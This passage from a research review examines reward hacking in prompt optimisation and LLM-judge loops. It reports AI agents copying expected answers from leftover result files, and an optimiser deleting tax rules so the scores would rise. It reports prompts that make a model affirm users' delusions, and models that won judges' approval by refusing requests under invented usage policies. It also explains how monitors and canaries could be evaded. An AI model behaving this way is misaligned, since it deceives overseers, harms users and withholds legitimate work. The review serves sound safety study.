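Even the fall of 11 points is only 1.7 standard errors, so 100 attempts are too few for a decision about release. A tester needs about 290 attempts with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in ASR from 20% to 30%.

The comparison should also include a run with no system prompt, because a check that compares each version only with the previous one can approve every update even if the model was safer with no added instructions. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a loop that improves a set of safety instructions and rejects any update that increases harmful answers on its development set. One version reduced failures overall, but the loop rejected it because one model's harmful answers rose from four to five. Yet GPT-5.3-Codex still fulfilled 3.3% of harmful requests with the full set of safeguards, compared with 0.0% without them. The safeguards also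 raised its completion of harmful agent tasks from 4.2% to 8.3%, although they reduced successful prompt injections from 18.0% to 10.0%.

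## Flawed rewards with no attacker, and what the optimised prompts reveal

A metric can also reward the wrong behaviour because its developer made a mistake. Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks around such mistakes, ran GEPA on each and studied the resulting prompts. They also trained the target model on the same rewards with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to raise its reward. This let them compare how much each method reveals to a person checking for reward hacking.

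### Three tasks with a built-in flaw

Hinted MMLU uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Half of the questions include a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the proxy reward for these questions goes to that answer. Biddulph and Carroll tested six kinds of hint separately, including a user's belief in one answer, a black square beside an option and a fake piece of grading code.

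Targeted Sycophancy simulates users who ask about a delusional idea, such as that new streetlights are watching them. Each message includes summaries of past conversations, one of which shows whether the user follows AI advice blindly or checks it. The proxy reward scores answers to sceptical users on five qualities, such as empathy and a realistic explanation, but scores answers to trusting users only on how strongly they agree with the user.

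In Word Chain, the model must link two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a set phrase, such as "fast food". It must then list as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. An LLM judge reads the whole response and gives no points if it rates any link as invalid, so the model can lose its reward by criticising its own links honestly.

| Task | True reward | What counts as hacking |
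|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | The correct answer, with or without a hint | Giving the hinted wrong answer |
| Targeted Sycophancy | The five qualities, for every user | Agreeing with a trusting user's delusion (at least 6 on a scale of 0 to 10) |
| Word Chain | The average of a score for the chain without its commentary and a score for genuine self-criticism | Giving no self-criticism, or taking it back at once |

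The target model was the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B. The optimiser model was GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, with three runs of each in every setting.

The hacking rate is the share of answers that hack, measured on held-out examples where hacking is possible. Monitor recall is the share of those hacking answers for which an LLM judge finds the hack stated in the text it inspects. That text is the optimised prompt for GEPA, and for reinforcement learning it is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Two people independently labelled 120 of the judges' decisions. The judges' decisions matched 88% of the human labels, and the two people agreed with each other on 93%.

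### High proxy reward, low true reward

The table shows the highest-scoring prompt for each of five settings.

| Setting | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU, black square | 0.89 | 0.39 | 100% |
| Hinted MMLU, grading code | 0.90 | 0.38 | 98% |
| Hinted MMLU, earlier answer by the assistant | 0.86 | 0.40 | 94% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

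These five are the best of many runs, so they show how far the optimisation can go rather than its typical result. All come from runs in which Biddulph and Carroll told the optimiser model to look for exploits.

The black-square figures show how strongly the flawed reward favours hacking. Following the hint on every hinted question earns 0.50. The other 0.39 comes from the unhinted half, where the proxy and true rewards agree, so the model answered about 78% of those questions correctly. If it had answered the hinted questions equally well, its true reward would have been about 0.78, but its proxy reward not much above 0.39. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring prompt would therefore reject, by a wide margin, a prompt that led the model to answer this way.

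The Targeted Sycophancy prompt sorts users into believers and sceptics. It tells the target model to assure believers that science supports their intuition, and to tell sceptics that there is no credible evidence and that they should see a professional. A developer who tested it only with sceptical users would see a careful assistant.

### Prompts stated the exploit more often than the model's reasoning did

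In all three tasks, prompts that caused frequent hacking usually described the exploit, and did so more consistently than the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. The gap was largest in Word Chain, where monitor recall was 0.01 for the trained models' reasoning and 0.93 for prompts with a hacking rate above 60% when the optimiser model had been asked for exploits.

This makes sense because an optimised prompt has to make a separate model hack, and the simplest way to do that is to tell the model how. A model trained by reinforcement learning has learned the behaviour in its weights, so it can hack without saying so. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose hacks that need no reasoning. For hacks that require planning, such as complex exploits in programming tasks, they expect prompts to be only about as readable as the model's reasoning.

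The size of the gap is less certain in Targeted Sycophancy. For trained models that hacked at least 80% of the time, recall was 0.45 with GPT-5 as the judge. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that it would be about 0.75 with Claude Opus 5. The two judges disagreed on 38.5% of the reasoning texts they compared in this task, but on only 9.6% of the prompts. Biddulph and Carroll say that prompts would still do better, though by a smaller margin.

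The judge also had a description of the exploit to look for, which a developer would not have. Recall therefore measures whether the prompt contains information about the exploit, not whether an uninformed reader would notice it. However, such a reader would easily notice the exploit in most of the published prompts. One, for example, includes an instruction in capitals for the target model to ignore factual correctness.

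The judge rarely raised false alarms in two tasks, flagging 4% of the prompts with low hacking rates in Targeted Sycophancy and 5% in Word Chain. In Hinted MMLU it flagged 54%, but most of these prompts did contain a bad instruction, to repeat an answer the assistant had given earlier. The user had told the target model not to do this, and the model often obeyed the user. When Biddulph and Carroll deleted that line from the user's message, the average proxy reward under one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87, so a dangerous prompt can look harmless in tests until the queries change.

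Long prompts are harder to check because many of their lines have no effect. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly remove pieces of a prompt and measure the reward. Prompts could shrink to less than half their length and keep at least 95% of the reward, and the exploit stayed visible. The prompt for the grading-code hint shrank from 742 characters to 208, while its proxy reward fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

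Even when an optimised prompt is readable, a developer who finds a strange line in it may not know which examples or scores produced that line. Liu, Xia and colleagues argue in *Reflection in the Dark* that GEPA's optimisation process remains a black box. When they gave GEPA a defective starting prompt, it lowered accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 23.81% to 13.50%.

### Editing the exploit out

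The optimised prompt usually states the exploit in words, so someone can delete it, which Biddulph and Carroll call prompt sanitisation. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each optimised prompt and a description of the hack, and told it to remove whatever would cause that hack and keep the rest. Across the three tasks, this lowered the proxy reward and the hacking rate and raised the true reward.

They give exact averages for Word Chain, including for a test in which the editor received only a general definition of hacking. The ± figures are standard errors across runs.

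| Word Chain prompts | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.392 ± 0.051 | 0.470 ± 0.099 |
| Edited with a description of the hack | 0.492 ± 0.034 | 0.247 ± 0.058 |
| Edited with a general definition | 0.412 ± 0.056 | 0.434 ± 0.099 |

Editing with knowledge of the hack roughly halved the hacking rate, but about a quarter of answers still used the hack. The drop is about two standard errors when the two averages are treated as independent. They are actually paired, because each edited prompt comes from an unedited one, so comparing within pairs would be more precise.

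Editing achieved very little when the editor had only the general definition. It left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique" because it lacked the information that every user's message asks for criticism. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. Anyone who reviews an optimised prompt should therefore read some typical queries first, since an instruction can look harmless without them.

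Editing a prompt to remove a known hack can also leave another in place. A Word Chain prompt that Biddulph and Carroll print as an example of successful editing still recommends linking words through "the", "a" or "of", and describes phrases such as "the car" as "acceptable and high-scoring". The task asks for set phrases, whose meaning isn't fully clear from their separate words, so this advice seems to exploit a lenient judge. The editor kept the advice because it didn't match the description of the known hack. The true reward would not expose it either, because half of that reward comes from the same judge model with the same grading instructions. The true rewards in the table may therefore be too high.

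Biddulph and Carroll also report that editing preserved legitimate gains. This was easier because half of the examples in Hinted MMLU and Targeted Sycophancy had a correct reward, so the optimiser model could learn something useful from them. In one Targeted Sycophancy prompt, the editor kept the advice for sceptical users and applied it to everyone. In one Hinted MMLU prompt, the editor left only an instruction about the format of the answer. If a flaw affected every example, there might be less worth keeping in the prompt.

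### What a clean-looking prompt can hide

Some prompts caused hacking without describing it. Calling the target model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy answers from the fake grading code more often. Telling it to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" led it to support delusions with pseudoscience. Most of these phrases were remnants the editor had missed, and Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person would notice them.

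That is probably true as long as editing happens after optimisation. A commenter on Biddulph's post *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026) points out that the process does not train the model to evade the people reading the prompt. This advantage could disappear if a developer put the editor inside the optimisation loop. The search would then select for prompts that still score well after editing, for example because their wording is indirect. Biddulph and Carroll did not test this.

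An optimised prompt may also not reveal faults the target model already had. In an early version of Word Chain, the user's message asked for a critical assessment less forcefully. The target model rarely criticised itself whatever the system prompt said, so the optimised prompts did not need to discourage criticism. A prompt mainly shows what the loop added, so a developer also needs to test the model's behaviour before optimisation.

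Finally, a prompt that contains no exploit doesn't prove that the reward is sound, because the search may have missed one. In two of the three tasks, reinforcement learning achieved a higher reward than any prompt, although it needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the target model.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same Qwen model and an equal number of attempts to find loopholes in simulated regulations. The table shows the share of known loopholes each method found.

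| Regulations | Evolutionary prompt search | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 32 based on real rules | 53.4% | 61.3% |
| 20 invented, with planted loopholes | 52.4% | 52.0% |
| The same 20, moved to fictional worlds | 59.5% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning did better only on the real rules. Liu and colleagues also highlight a 25-fold gap in scores between reinforcement learning and a simpler prompting method, but that figure comes from a single social-media example. Wahi rightly warns against treating it as a general measure of how much more reinforcement learning hacks than the prompting method does.

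All of Biddulph and Carroll's results come from one target model. They expect other models to respond similarly to a clearly stated exploit, since the tasks are simple. This may not hold for models with more safety training, which might refuse to tell a deluded user that the delusion is true.

### Optimiser models seldom wrote exploits unless told to

Biddulph and Carroll found that their optimiser models "seemed reluctant to suggest reward hacking", probably because of their safety training. They added a paragraph that told the optimiser model to write whatever strategies raise the reward, and assured it that the setting was simulated and nobody would be harmed. Three of their four versions of GEPA used this paragraph, so most of the prompts behind the main finding came from an optimiser model that had been asked for exploits.

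In Hinted MMLU, the paragraph hardly changed how clearly prompts described the hack. In Targeted Sycophancy and Word Chain, only one of the nine runs without the paragraph, a Word Chain run, reached a hacking rate above 60%. Its prompts had a recall of 0.32, compared with 0.93 for similarly harmful prompts written with the paragraph.

The runs without the paragraph are closest to what an ordinary developer would do. They suggest that a flawed reward may often fail to produce a hacking prompt, but that any hacking prompt it does produce may be harder to recognise. One run is far from enough to estimate either effect. Biddulph and Carroll conclude that the paragraph is not the main reason for the advantage of prompts over reasoning, since 0.32 is still well above 0.01. The direction of the result is convincing, but its usual size without the paragraph is unknown.

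It is also unclear how much of the difference was due to reluctance. The paragraph raised the final proxy reward by 0.060 in Hinted MMLU, 0.045 in Targeted Sycophancy and 0.059 in Word Chain, but only the Hinted MMLU gain was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In Word Chain, the reward rose by a further 0.177 when the optimiser model was shown answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that the optimiser models were not only reluctant to write the exploit but also had trouble finding it.

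A model's reluctance also depends on how the request is worded. Liu and colleagues found that their model often refused when they asked it directly for loopholes, but almost never when they asked it to maximise a score under the same rules. An optimiser model may write an exploit without recognising it as one. By contrast, when GPT-4.1 wrote safety instructions without being asked, the requests it had received were openly harmful.

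The optimiser model's training therefore also affects safety, alongside the metric and the inputs. Two developers with the same metric, queries and target model could get prompts that differ in safety because they chose different optimiser models. However, a single added paragraph can weaken an optimiser model's caution. That paragraph is useful in a separate test run to find flaws in the metric, but it does not belong in the run that produces the real prompt.

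### Limiting edits does not limit behaviour

Allowing only short prompts or small edits may not contain the damage from a flawed reward, and Wahi's formal comparison explains why. It covers three ways to raise a score: changing a model's weights, generating several answers and selecting the highest-scoring one, and revising the prompt. All three change how likely the system is to return each possible answer.

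Wahi measures this change as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answers after and before optimisation:

$$d(\pi,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability of answer y to query x before optimisation, and π(y | x) is the probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. Let Δg be the change that optimisation makes to the gap between proxy and true reward, Ĵ − J. If the metric's errors on individual answers all lie within a range of width M, the size of this change has an upper limit:

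$$|\Delta g| \;\le\; M\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(\pi,\pi_0)}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, M is at most 2, so a divergence of 0.02 could widen the gap by at most 0.2. Limiting how far behaviour diverges therefore limits how much additional error the optimisation can exploit, but the bound quickly becomes too loose to help. Selecting the best of four answers has a divergence of up to 0.64, for which the formula allows the gap to grow by 1.13, even though the gap could not exceed 1 if the two rewards agreed on average at the start.

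Training can penalise this divergence directly, and selection limits it through the number of answers generated. A limit on prompt length does neither. The shortened grading-code prompt kept almost all of the proxy reward that came from hacking with only 208 characters. A limit on edits per round is even weaker, because one edit can replace a large block of text and many small edits can add up.

A small divergence doesn't make one method safer than another either. Wahi shows this with an example in which all three possible answers have a true reward of 0, but the metric gives the second answer a score of 1.

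| Distribution | Probabilities of the three answers | Divergence from the start | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

Distribution B is about 20 times closer to the start than A, but it has the larger gap because it moves towards the answer that the metric overrates, while A moves away from it. Divergence alone therefore cannot show whether weights, selection or prompts are most vulnerable to a flawed metric.

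In a second numerical example, with five possible answers, the effect of the metric's error depended heavily on which answers it overrated. Wahi used a deliberately restricted method as a stand-in for prompt optimisation. When the metric overrated two rare answers, this method raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.60, because it could not concentrate entirely on them. When the metric overrated the most common answer, the true reward fell to 0.04. Real prompts may behave differently, since Wahi computed these results from invented probabilities without running a language model.

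Measuring the divergence of a real system is also difficult, because it requires answer probabilities that companies hosting models may not provide. A practical substitute is to keep a fixed set of queries out of the optimisation and compare the target model's answers to them before and after each prompt change.

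## Faulty judges in working optimisation loops

Biddulph and Carroll built flaws into their rewards on purpose, but flaws also appear unplanned in working systems. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes eleven that emerged during several months of prompt optimisation in production. Nine of the ten test suites, with 9 to 100 cases each, tested agents that review contracts or check documents against compliance rules. The tenth tested an LLM judge that rates the quality of code in 54 repositories.

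Most of the loops improved an agent's prompt. In the code suite, the loop improved the judge's own prompt, so the judge was the target model. The metric was the distance between the judge's ratings and a set of reference ratings.

### Four incidents

In an early version of the code loop, the optimiser model proposed a prompt in which a placeholder replaced the entire rubric. Without marking instructions, the judge returned prose with no ratings, and the program that reads the ratings silently entered a 3 for every quality. The loop's metric was the mean absolute error, the average distance from the reference ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. The original judge had given many 4s and 5s, and a flat 3 was slightly closer to the human average. The error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software chose the prompt without a rubric.

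A developer can prevent this by counting unreadable output as a failure. Calculating beforehand how well a constant answer would score also helps. Here, that would have shown that the original judge was already less accurate than a program that always answers 3.

In the compliance suites, an LLM judge compares the agent's explanation of a violation with a human reviewer's. This judge tended to fail correct explanations that lacked certain standard terms. The optimiser model changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at identifying defects.

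The size of the jump from 23.1% to 80.0% is uncertain. No compliance suite has more than 19 cases, and a single suite that small can't produce both percentages (23.1% is 3 of 13, for example, while 80.0% could be 12 of 15). Either Wahi pooled several suites, or the two figures cover different cases.

Wrong reference answers caused a more serious failure. Human reviewers had marked contract clauses as violations or not, and a program converted their decisions into labels. If a particular string was missing from a record, the program labelled the clause compliant, even if the reviewer had called it a violation in a comment. This mislabelled an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and scored the report as a false alarm. To remove the false alarm, the optimiser model deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.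 A better judge would not have helped, because this judge applied the label correctly.

In the last incident, agents could read files during early test runs, and earlier results were still in their workspace. An agent would list the directory, open a results file and copy the expected answer to its current case word for word. The reported score on a 47-case contract suite was 100%, compared with 68.1% in a clean run without the old results or the tools to read files. Across six suites, the reported score was always 100% in the cheating runs and ranged from 35.3% to 88.9% in clean runs. Cheating may not explain the whole gap, since removing the tools made a few cases in one clean run time out.

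The optimiser model did not cause the copying, but copying makes optimisation pointless because, if every prompt gets a perfect score, the scores do not distinguish good prompts from bad ones.

### Why the errors did not average out

Random scoring errors partly cancel in an average over many cases. They cancel much less in a comparison between two prompts, which depends only on the cases where the prompts lead to different results. Suppose a suite has N cases, and a rule in the prompt corrects the agent's answer on k of them. If e of those k cases have inverted labels, deleting the rule changes the measured pass rate by

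$$\frac{e-(k-e)}{N} = \frac{2e-k}{N}$$

Deleting the rule therefore raises the score whenever more than half of the cases that test it have wrong labels, however accurate the other labels are. If only one case in a suite of 17 tests a tax rule, a wrong label on that case is enough.

Wahi concludes that optimisation exploits the metric's errors instead of averaging them out. This holds when the errors consistently favour some behaviour, as they did in all four incidents. The optimiser model also has to come up with that behaviour, so it does not always exploit the judge's worst error.

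Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used reinforcement learning to test which of a judge's errors a model learns to exploit. They first taught a small model to occasionally give 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone bracket, and then trained it on mathematics problems with LLM judges as the only reward. For each kind of answer, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. In the 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it always exploited the kind with the highest product first. The judge's error rate alone predicted the first kind exploited in only six of those runs.

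A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9%) in all three runs, and the less accurate one (93.3%) in only one. In prompt optimisation, the optimiser model's habits may similarly determine which of the judge's errors it finds, but Lyu and colleagues did not test that.

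*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reproduced the problem without changing any weights. A model wrote eight Python functions in each of 12 rounds, and the two best functions from each round guided the next. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8. On a task about merging overlapping intervals, 90 of 96 functions in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests. The winning function wrongly merged intervals that do not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks.

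Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and the effect appeared on only two of four small tasks. Gozel's evidence is still stronger than Wahi's field report because it comes from hidden tests and repeated runs.

### Separate roles and checks that overrule a judge

Wahi responded to the incidents with a system called PROCTOR, which divides the work among four components. Only the orchestrator can run tests, read files or change the prompt. The other three are language models without tools.

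1. The Critic reads the prompt and the failed training cases and explains the failures. It may not write prompt text.
2. The optimiser model drafts a patch based on the explanation.
3. The orchestrator runs mechanical checks. A patch may add at most one example and make at most two edits, or five if the Critic has asked for a restructuring. It may not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and it must leave the output format unchanged.
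4. The Teacher, which is an LLM judge, reads the patch and accepts or rejects it.
5. The orchestrator applies the patch, runs the training cases again and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

Let S be the current prompt, p the patch and S ⊕ p the patched prompt. M(p) and T(p) are 1 if the mechanical checks and the Teacher accept the patch, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. PROCTOR keeps a patch only if

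$$M(p)=1,\quad T(p)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad R(S\oplus p)\ge R(S)$$

If a patch fails a mechanical check, the Teacher cannot override that result. These checks also use very few resources. In a run on the 100-case suite, the three language models used about 15,000 tokens and the tests used about 45 million.

Wahi's description of the design as demoting the judge "from oracle to advisor" is true of the Teacher but not of the judge that scores the agent's answers. In the two contract suites, an LLM judge decides whether each answer passes, so R consists of its verdicts, and a patch that exploits this judge easily gets through the final step. For example, the preamble of standard terms could be a single edit that doesn't change the output format, and then only the Teacher could have stopped it.

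### Held-out sets and impossible cases

PROCTOR also sets aside about a fifth of the cases at the start. The three language models never receive them, and the orchestrator records only their overall pass rate. If the training score rises but the held-out score does not, the software warns that the prompt may be fitting the training cases too closely.

Held-out cases offer less protection than they seem to. Suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set, so none of the seven compliance suites has one. In the 100-case suite, the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement was general, but the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and repeating a test can change the result by one case.

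A larger problem is that held-out cases usually share the metric's faults. They would probably not have exposed any of the four incidents.

| Incident | Why held-out cases would probably miss it | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Gutted prompt | The software would enter a 3 for them too | Count unreadable output as a failure |
| Standard terms | The same judge would reward the same words | Have a person or a different judge grade the explanations |
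| Inverted labels | The same program labelled them | Compare labels with the reviewers' comments |
| Copied answers | Their answers could be in the old results too | Remove the agent's access to the files |

A held-out check needs a second source of judgement to find errors in a judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers to new kinds of question twice, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. If the gap between the two grades grows, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge.

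Gozel's results show why the second source should be independent. In one defence, the judge solves the task itself before seeing any candidates, then accepts only those that match its solution. On the interval task, this reduced the number of wrong functions with high scores from 90 and 93 to zero in both runs. On a task about reading durations, it raised the number from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong. Developers can test for this with little effort by asking the judge to solve some tasks and checking its solutions against hidden tests. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts, while Opus 4.8 solved it in one of three. When Haiku was the judge, only 4 of the run's 96 functions scored highly but failed the hidden tests.

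A badly written test case exposed the copied answers in Wahi's study. To pass it, an agent had to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest review would do this, yet the cheating agents passed. PROCTOR now deliberately includes such impossible cases, which Wahi calls canaries, and a perfect score on a suite that contains one triggers an investigation.

However, a canary is a deliberately wrong label. If the Critic sees it among the failed cases, the optimiser model may write a rule to satisfy it, just as it deleted the tax rules to satisfy an inverted label. Wahi warns against counting canaries in the main quality score when formally comparing optimisation methods. It would be sensible to keep them out of the Critic's material as well.

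### Thirteen rejections and the faults left open

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds across the ten suites.

| Reason | Number | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Lower pass rate after the patch | 6 | The Teacher had approved these patches |
| Instruction to read files or run commands | 3 | The mechanical check recognised the wording |
| Too many examples | 2 | The optimiser model's own instructions allowed more |
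| Placeholder instead of the rubric | 1 | The gutted prompt |
| Impossible case passed | 1 | The copied answers |

Wahi overstates the record by presenting each of these as a bad change that the safeguards prevented. By Wahi's own account, the software selected the gutted prompt, and only a human check caught it. The two patches with too many examples may have been harmless, because the optimiser model's instructions allowed three examples and the mechanical check allowed one. That leaves ten changes that fit Wahi's description. Wahi did not count the bad patches that got through or run a comparison without the safeguards, so the share of bad patches that the safeguards stop is unknown.

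The six reversals also show that the Teacher's approval is weak evidence that a patch helps. After one approved patch, a suite's pass rate fell from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi acknowledges that the Teacher has the same weaknesses as other LLM judges and reads text written to persuade it. After a rejection, the optimiser model can revise the patch up to three times and retains the Teacher's objections, so a patch accepted on the last attempt may have won approval without improving.

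Three of the eleven faults have no mechanical remedy. One is poor judgement of severity. In one contract, a judge failed an agent because it reported an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal rather than a stray semicolon. Another is that judges tend to fail correct explanations that use unexpected words. The preamble of standard terms raised scores because of this tendency, so a similar exploit could happen again.

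Leniency has only a partial remedy, and Wahi has not measured how well that remedy works. One judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained passwords and discarded every error message, and it described the error handling as defensive. Its assessment covered the relevant lines but got them wrong, so an instruction to pay closer attention would probably not help.

### Did only reordering the judge's output help?

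Wahi also tried to improve the code judge by rewriting its prompt in six rounds, and concludes that changing the rubric did not help and that the only reliable gain came from making the judge write its explanation before its score. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Repositories (of 54) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
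| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi measures the gain from the worst round, as a rise from 42.6% to 51.9%. The judge agreed on only three more repositories than it did with the original rubric. Even if none moved the other way, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. The fall in error from 0.67 to 0.57 is somewhat better evidence, but it also comes from a single run.

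It is just as unclear whether the other changes failed. The results of rounds 1 to 5 differ by at most two repositories, and two of the changes targeted a single type of defect that few repositories may have had. Round 6 kept the rubric from round 5, so the earlier changes may have become useful once the explanation came first. Testing the original rubric with the explanation first would show whether they did.

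The reference ratings are another weakness. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model tuned to match their ratings labelled the other 39, so the table mostly measures agreement between two models. In Wahi's example of overfitting, a judge prompt agreed with the engineers on 80% of 15 repositories but with the reference ratings on only 51.9% of all 54. That fall may partly reflect the change from human to model-written labels rather than overfitting.

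Other research only partly supports this conclusion. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation that judges write before their verdict and found that they generally got worse on easier comparisons. On harder ones, the results were mixed, and a few of the best models stayed the same or improved slightly. So writing an explanation first often seems to help, but not always.

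*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the claim that rewriting a judge's instructions achieves nothing. The study repeatedly optimised the prompts of two LLM judges that scored customer conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation. It used five methods, including GEPA, SIMBA and one that rewrites only the rubric. After Kleinkop and colleagues deliberately shifted the scores that the conversations deserved, the judges agreed less with human ratings, and optimisation restored that agreement. No method was best in every setting. They tested each condition on three streams of 500 messages, far more data than Wahi had, but they also gave the optimisers human ratings that a deployed system would rarely have in such numbers.

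### The case for better judges and rubrics

If a loop exploits a judge's mistakes, one possible remedy is to use a more accurate judge. The best evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on medical questions with a weak judge and with a strong one. At regular intervals, they measured the share of rubric points newly credited by the judge that three stronger models all rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. With the strong judge, scores on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, also kept improving until the end of training.

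Problems remained even with the strong judge. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Training mostly improved completeness, while factual accuracy and conciseness declined. A better judge applies a rubric more accurately, but it cannot make up for what the rubric leaves out.

Judges that reason before scoring have a similar mixed record. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that training with judges that did not reason led to reward hacking, while models trained with reasoning judges got high scores from a stronger reference judge. But these models got their high scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it and declaring the refusal appropriate. On a creative-writing benchmark, a small model using this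 trick beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons. A stronger judge used as a check can therefore make the same mistake as the judge used in training.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful case at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. Nubank optimised its judges' prompts with GEPA and trusted a judge only where human raters agreed sufficiently with each other. With well-specified rubrics, judge models of different sizes and from different companies gave stable scores. In a comparison with real customers, a new agent for card deliveries raised a satisfaction score by 37 points and the share of problems solved without staff by 29 points. The judges' scores also predicted results with customers well.

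This shows that optimised judges can be useful in production, but not that they are enough on their own. Domain experts wrote the agents' prompts, and customers provided a test that no judge controlled. Wahi's loops had no comparable outside measure. Combining a good judge with an independent test of the outcome seems a better approach than relying on a perfect rubric or mechanical checks alone.

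The choice of judge also affects how well a prompt scores with other judges. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that prompts optimised with a lenient judge transferred better to a strict judge than prompts optimised with a strict judge did to a lenient one, and it recommends using permissive judges. Wahi regards leniency as a weakness that optimisers exploit. Both views can be right, because a prompt may score well with many judges and still produce poor legal advice.

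### Accidents and attackers

Wahi designed these safeguards against accidents, and none of the 13 logged events involved an outside attacker. The limits on access are the most likely to stop one, because an agent that cannot open the answer files cannot copy from them, even if instructed to. Separate roles prevent a compromised optimiser model from applying its own patch, and persuasive text cannot bypass the format check.

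The other checks are easier to get around. The scan for forbidden instructions detects only listed phrases, and Wahi keeps the list private because publishing it would show attackers how to avoid the scan. The limits on edits and examples slow down a loop that memorises its training cases, but a harmful rule can fit into one edit. An attacker who knows which of the suite's 47 cases is the canary could copy the answers to the other 46, which would give a score of 97.9% without raising an alarm.

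PROCTOR also offers little protection against poisoned tasks or replaced scores. A backdoor that leaves the pass rate unchanged satisfies the acceptance rule, and an attacker who replaces the scores controls R directly. The Teacher might notice a suspicious rule in the patch, but it is the least reliable safeguard.

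## Profit and accuracy objectives that leave out harm

A prompt can become harmful even when the metric measures exactly what its owner wants. If a shop tunes a pricing prompt for profit and profit rises, the proxy reward and the true reward rise together, so this is not reward hacking. The harm falls on customers, and neither reward includes it.

The earlier formula, h(a − r), suggests two ways this can happen. The metric may score harmful behaviour higher than harmless behaviour, as profit does for overpricing and as the correctness score seems to have done for harmful answers. Alternatively, the training data may contain no cases where the harm could occur, so that h is zero. For example, an agent tuned on ordinary emails gets no score for how it handles an email with hidden instructions.

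### Two pricing agents with shared instructions

In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) studied profit in a simulated market with two GPT-5.2 agents. Each agent set the price of one product in each of 30 periods. It had access to its own costs, sales and profit, but only to its rival's price, and the two could not exchange messages.

Tian compared their behaviour with two reference prices. At the competitive price, neither seller can earn more by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both products would charge. In slightly simplified notation,

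$$p_i^{\text{comp}} = \arg\max_{p_i}\; q_i(p_i,\,p_{-i}^{\text{comp}})\,(p_i - c_i), \qquad p^{\text{mon}} = \arg\max_{p}\; \sum_i q_i(p)\,(p_i - c_i)$$

where qᵢ is the number of units of product i sold, cᵢ is its unit cost and p₋ᵢ is the rival's price. The monopoly price is higher because a single owner still gets the money when a price rise sends customers to the other product. When rivals keep prices above the competitive level just by watching each other's prices, economists call it tacit collusion.

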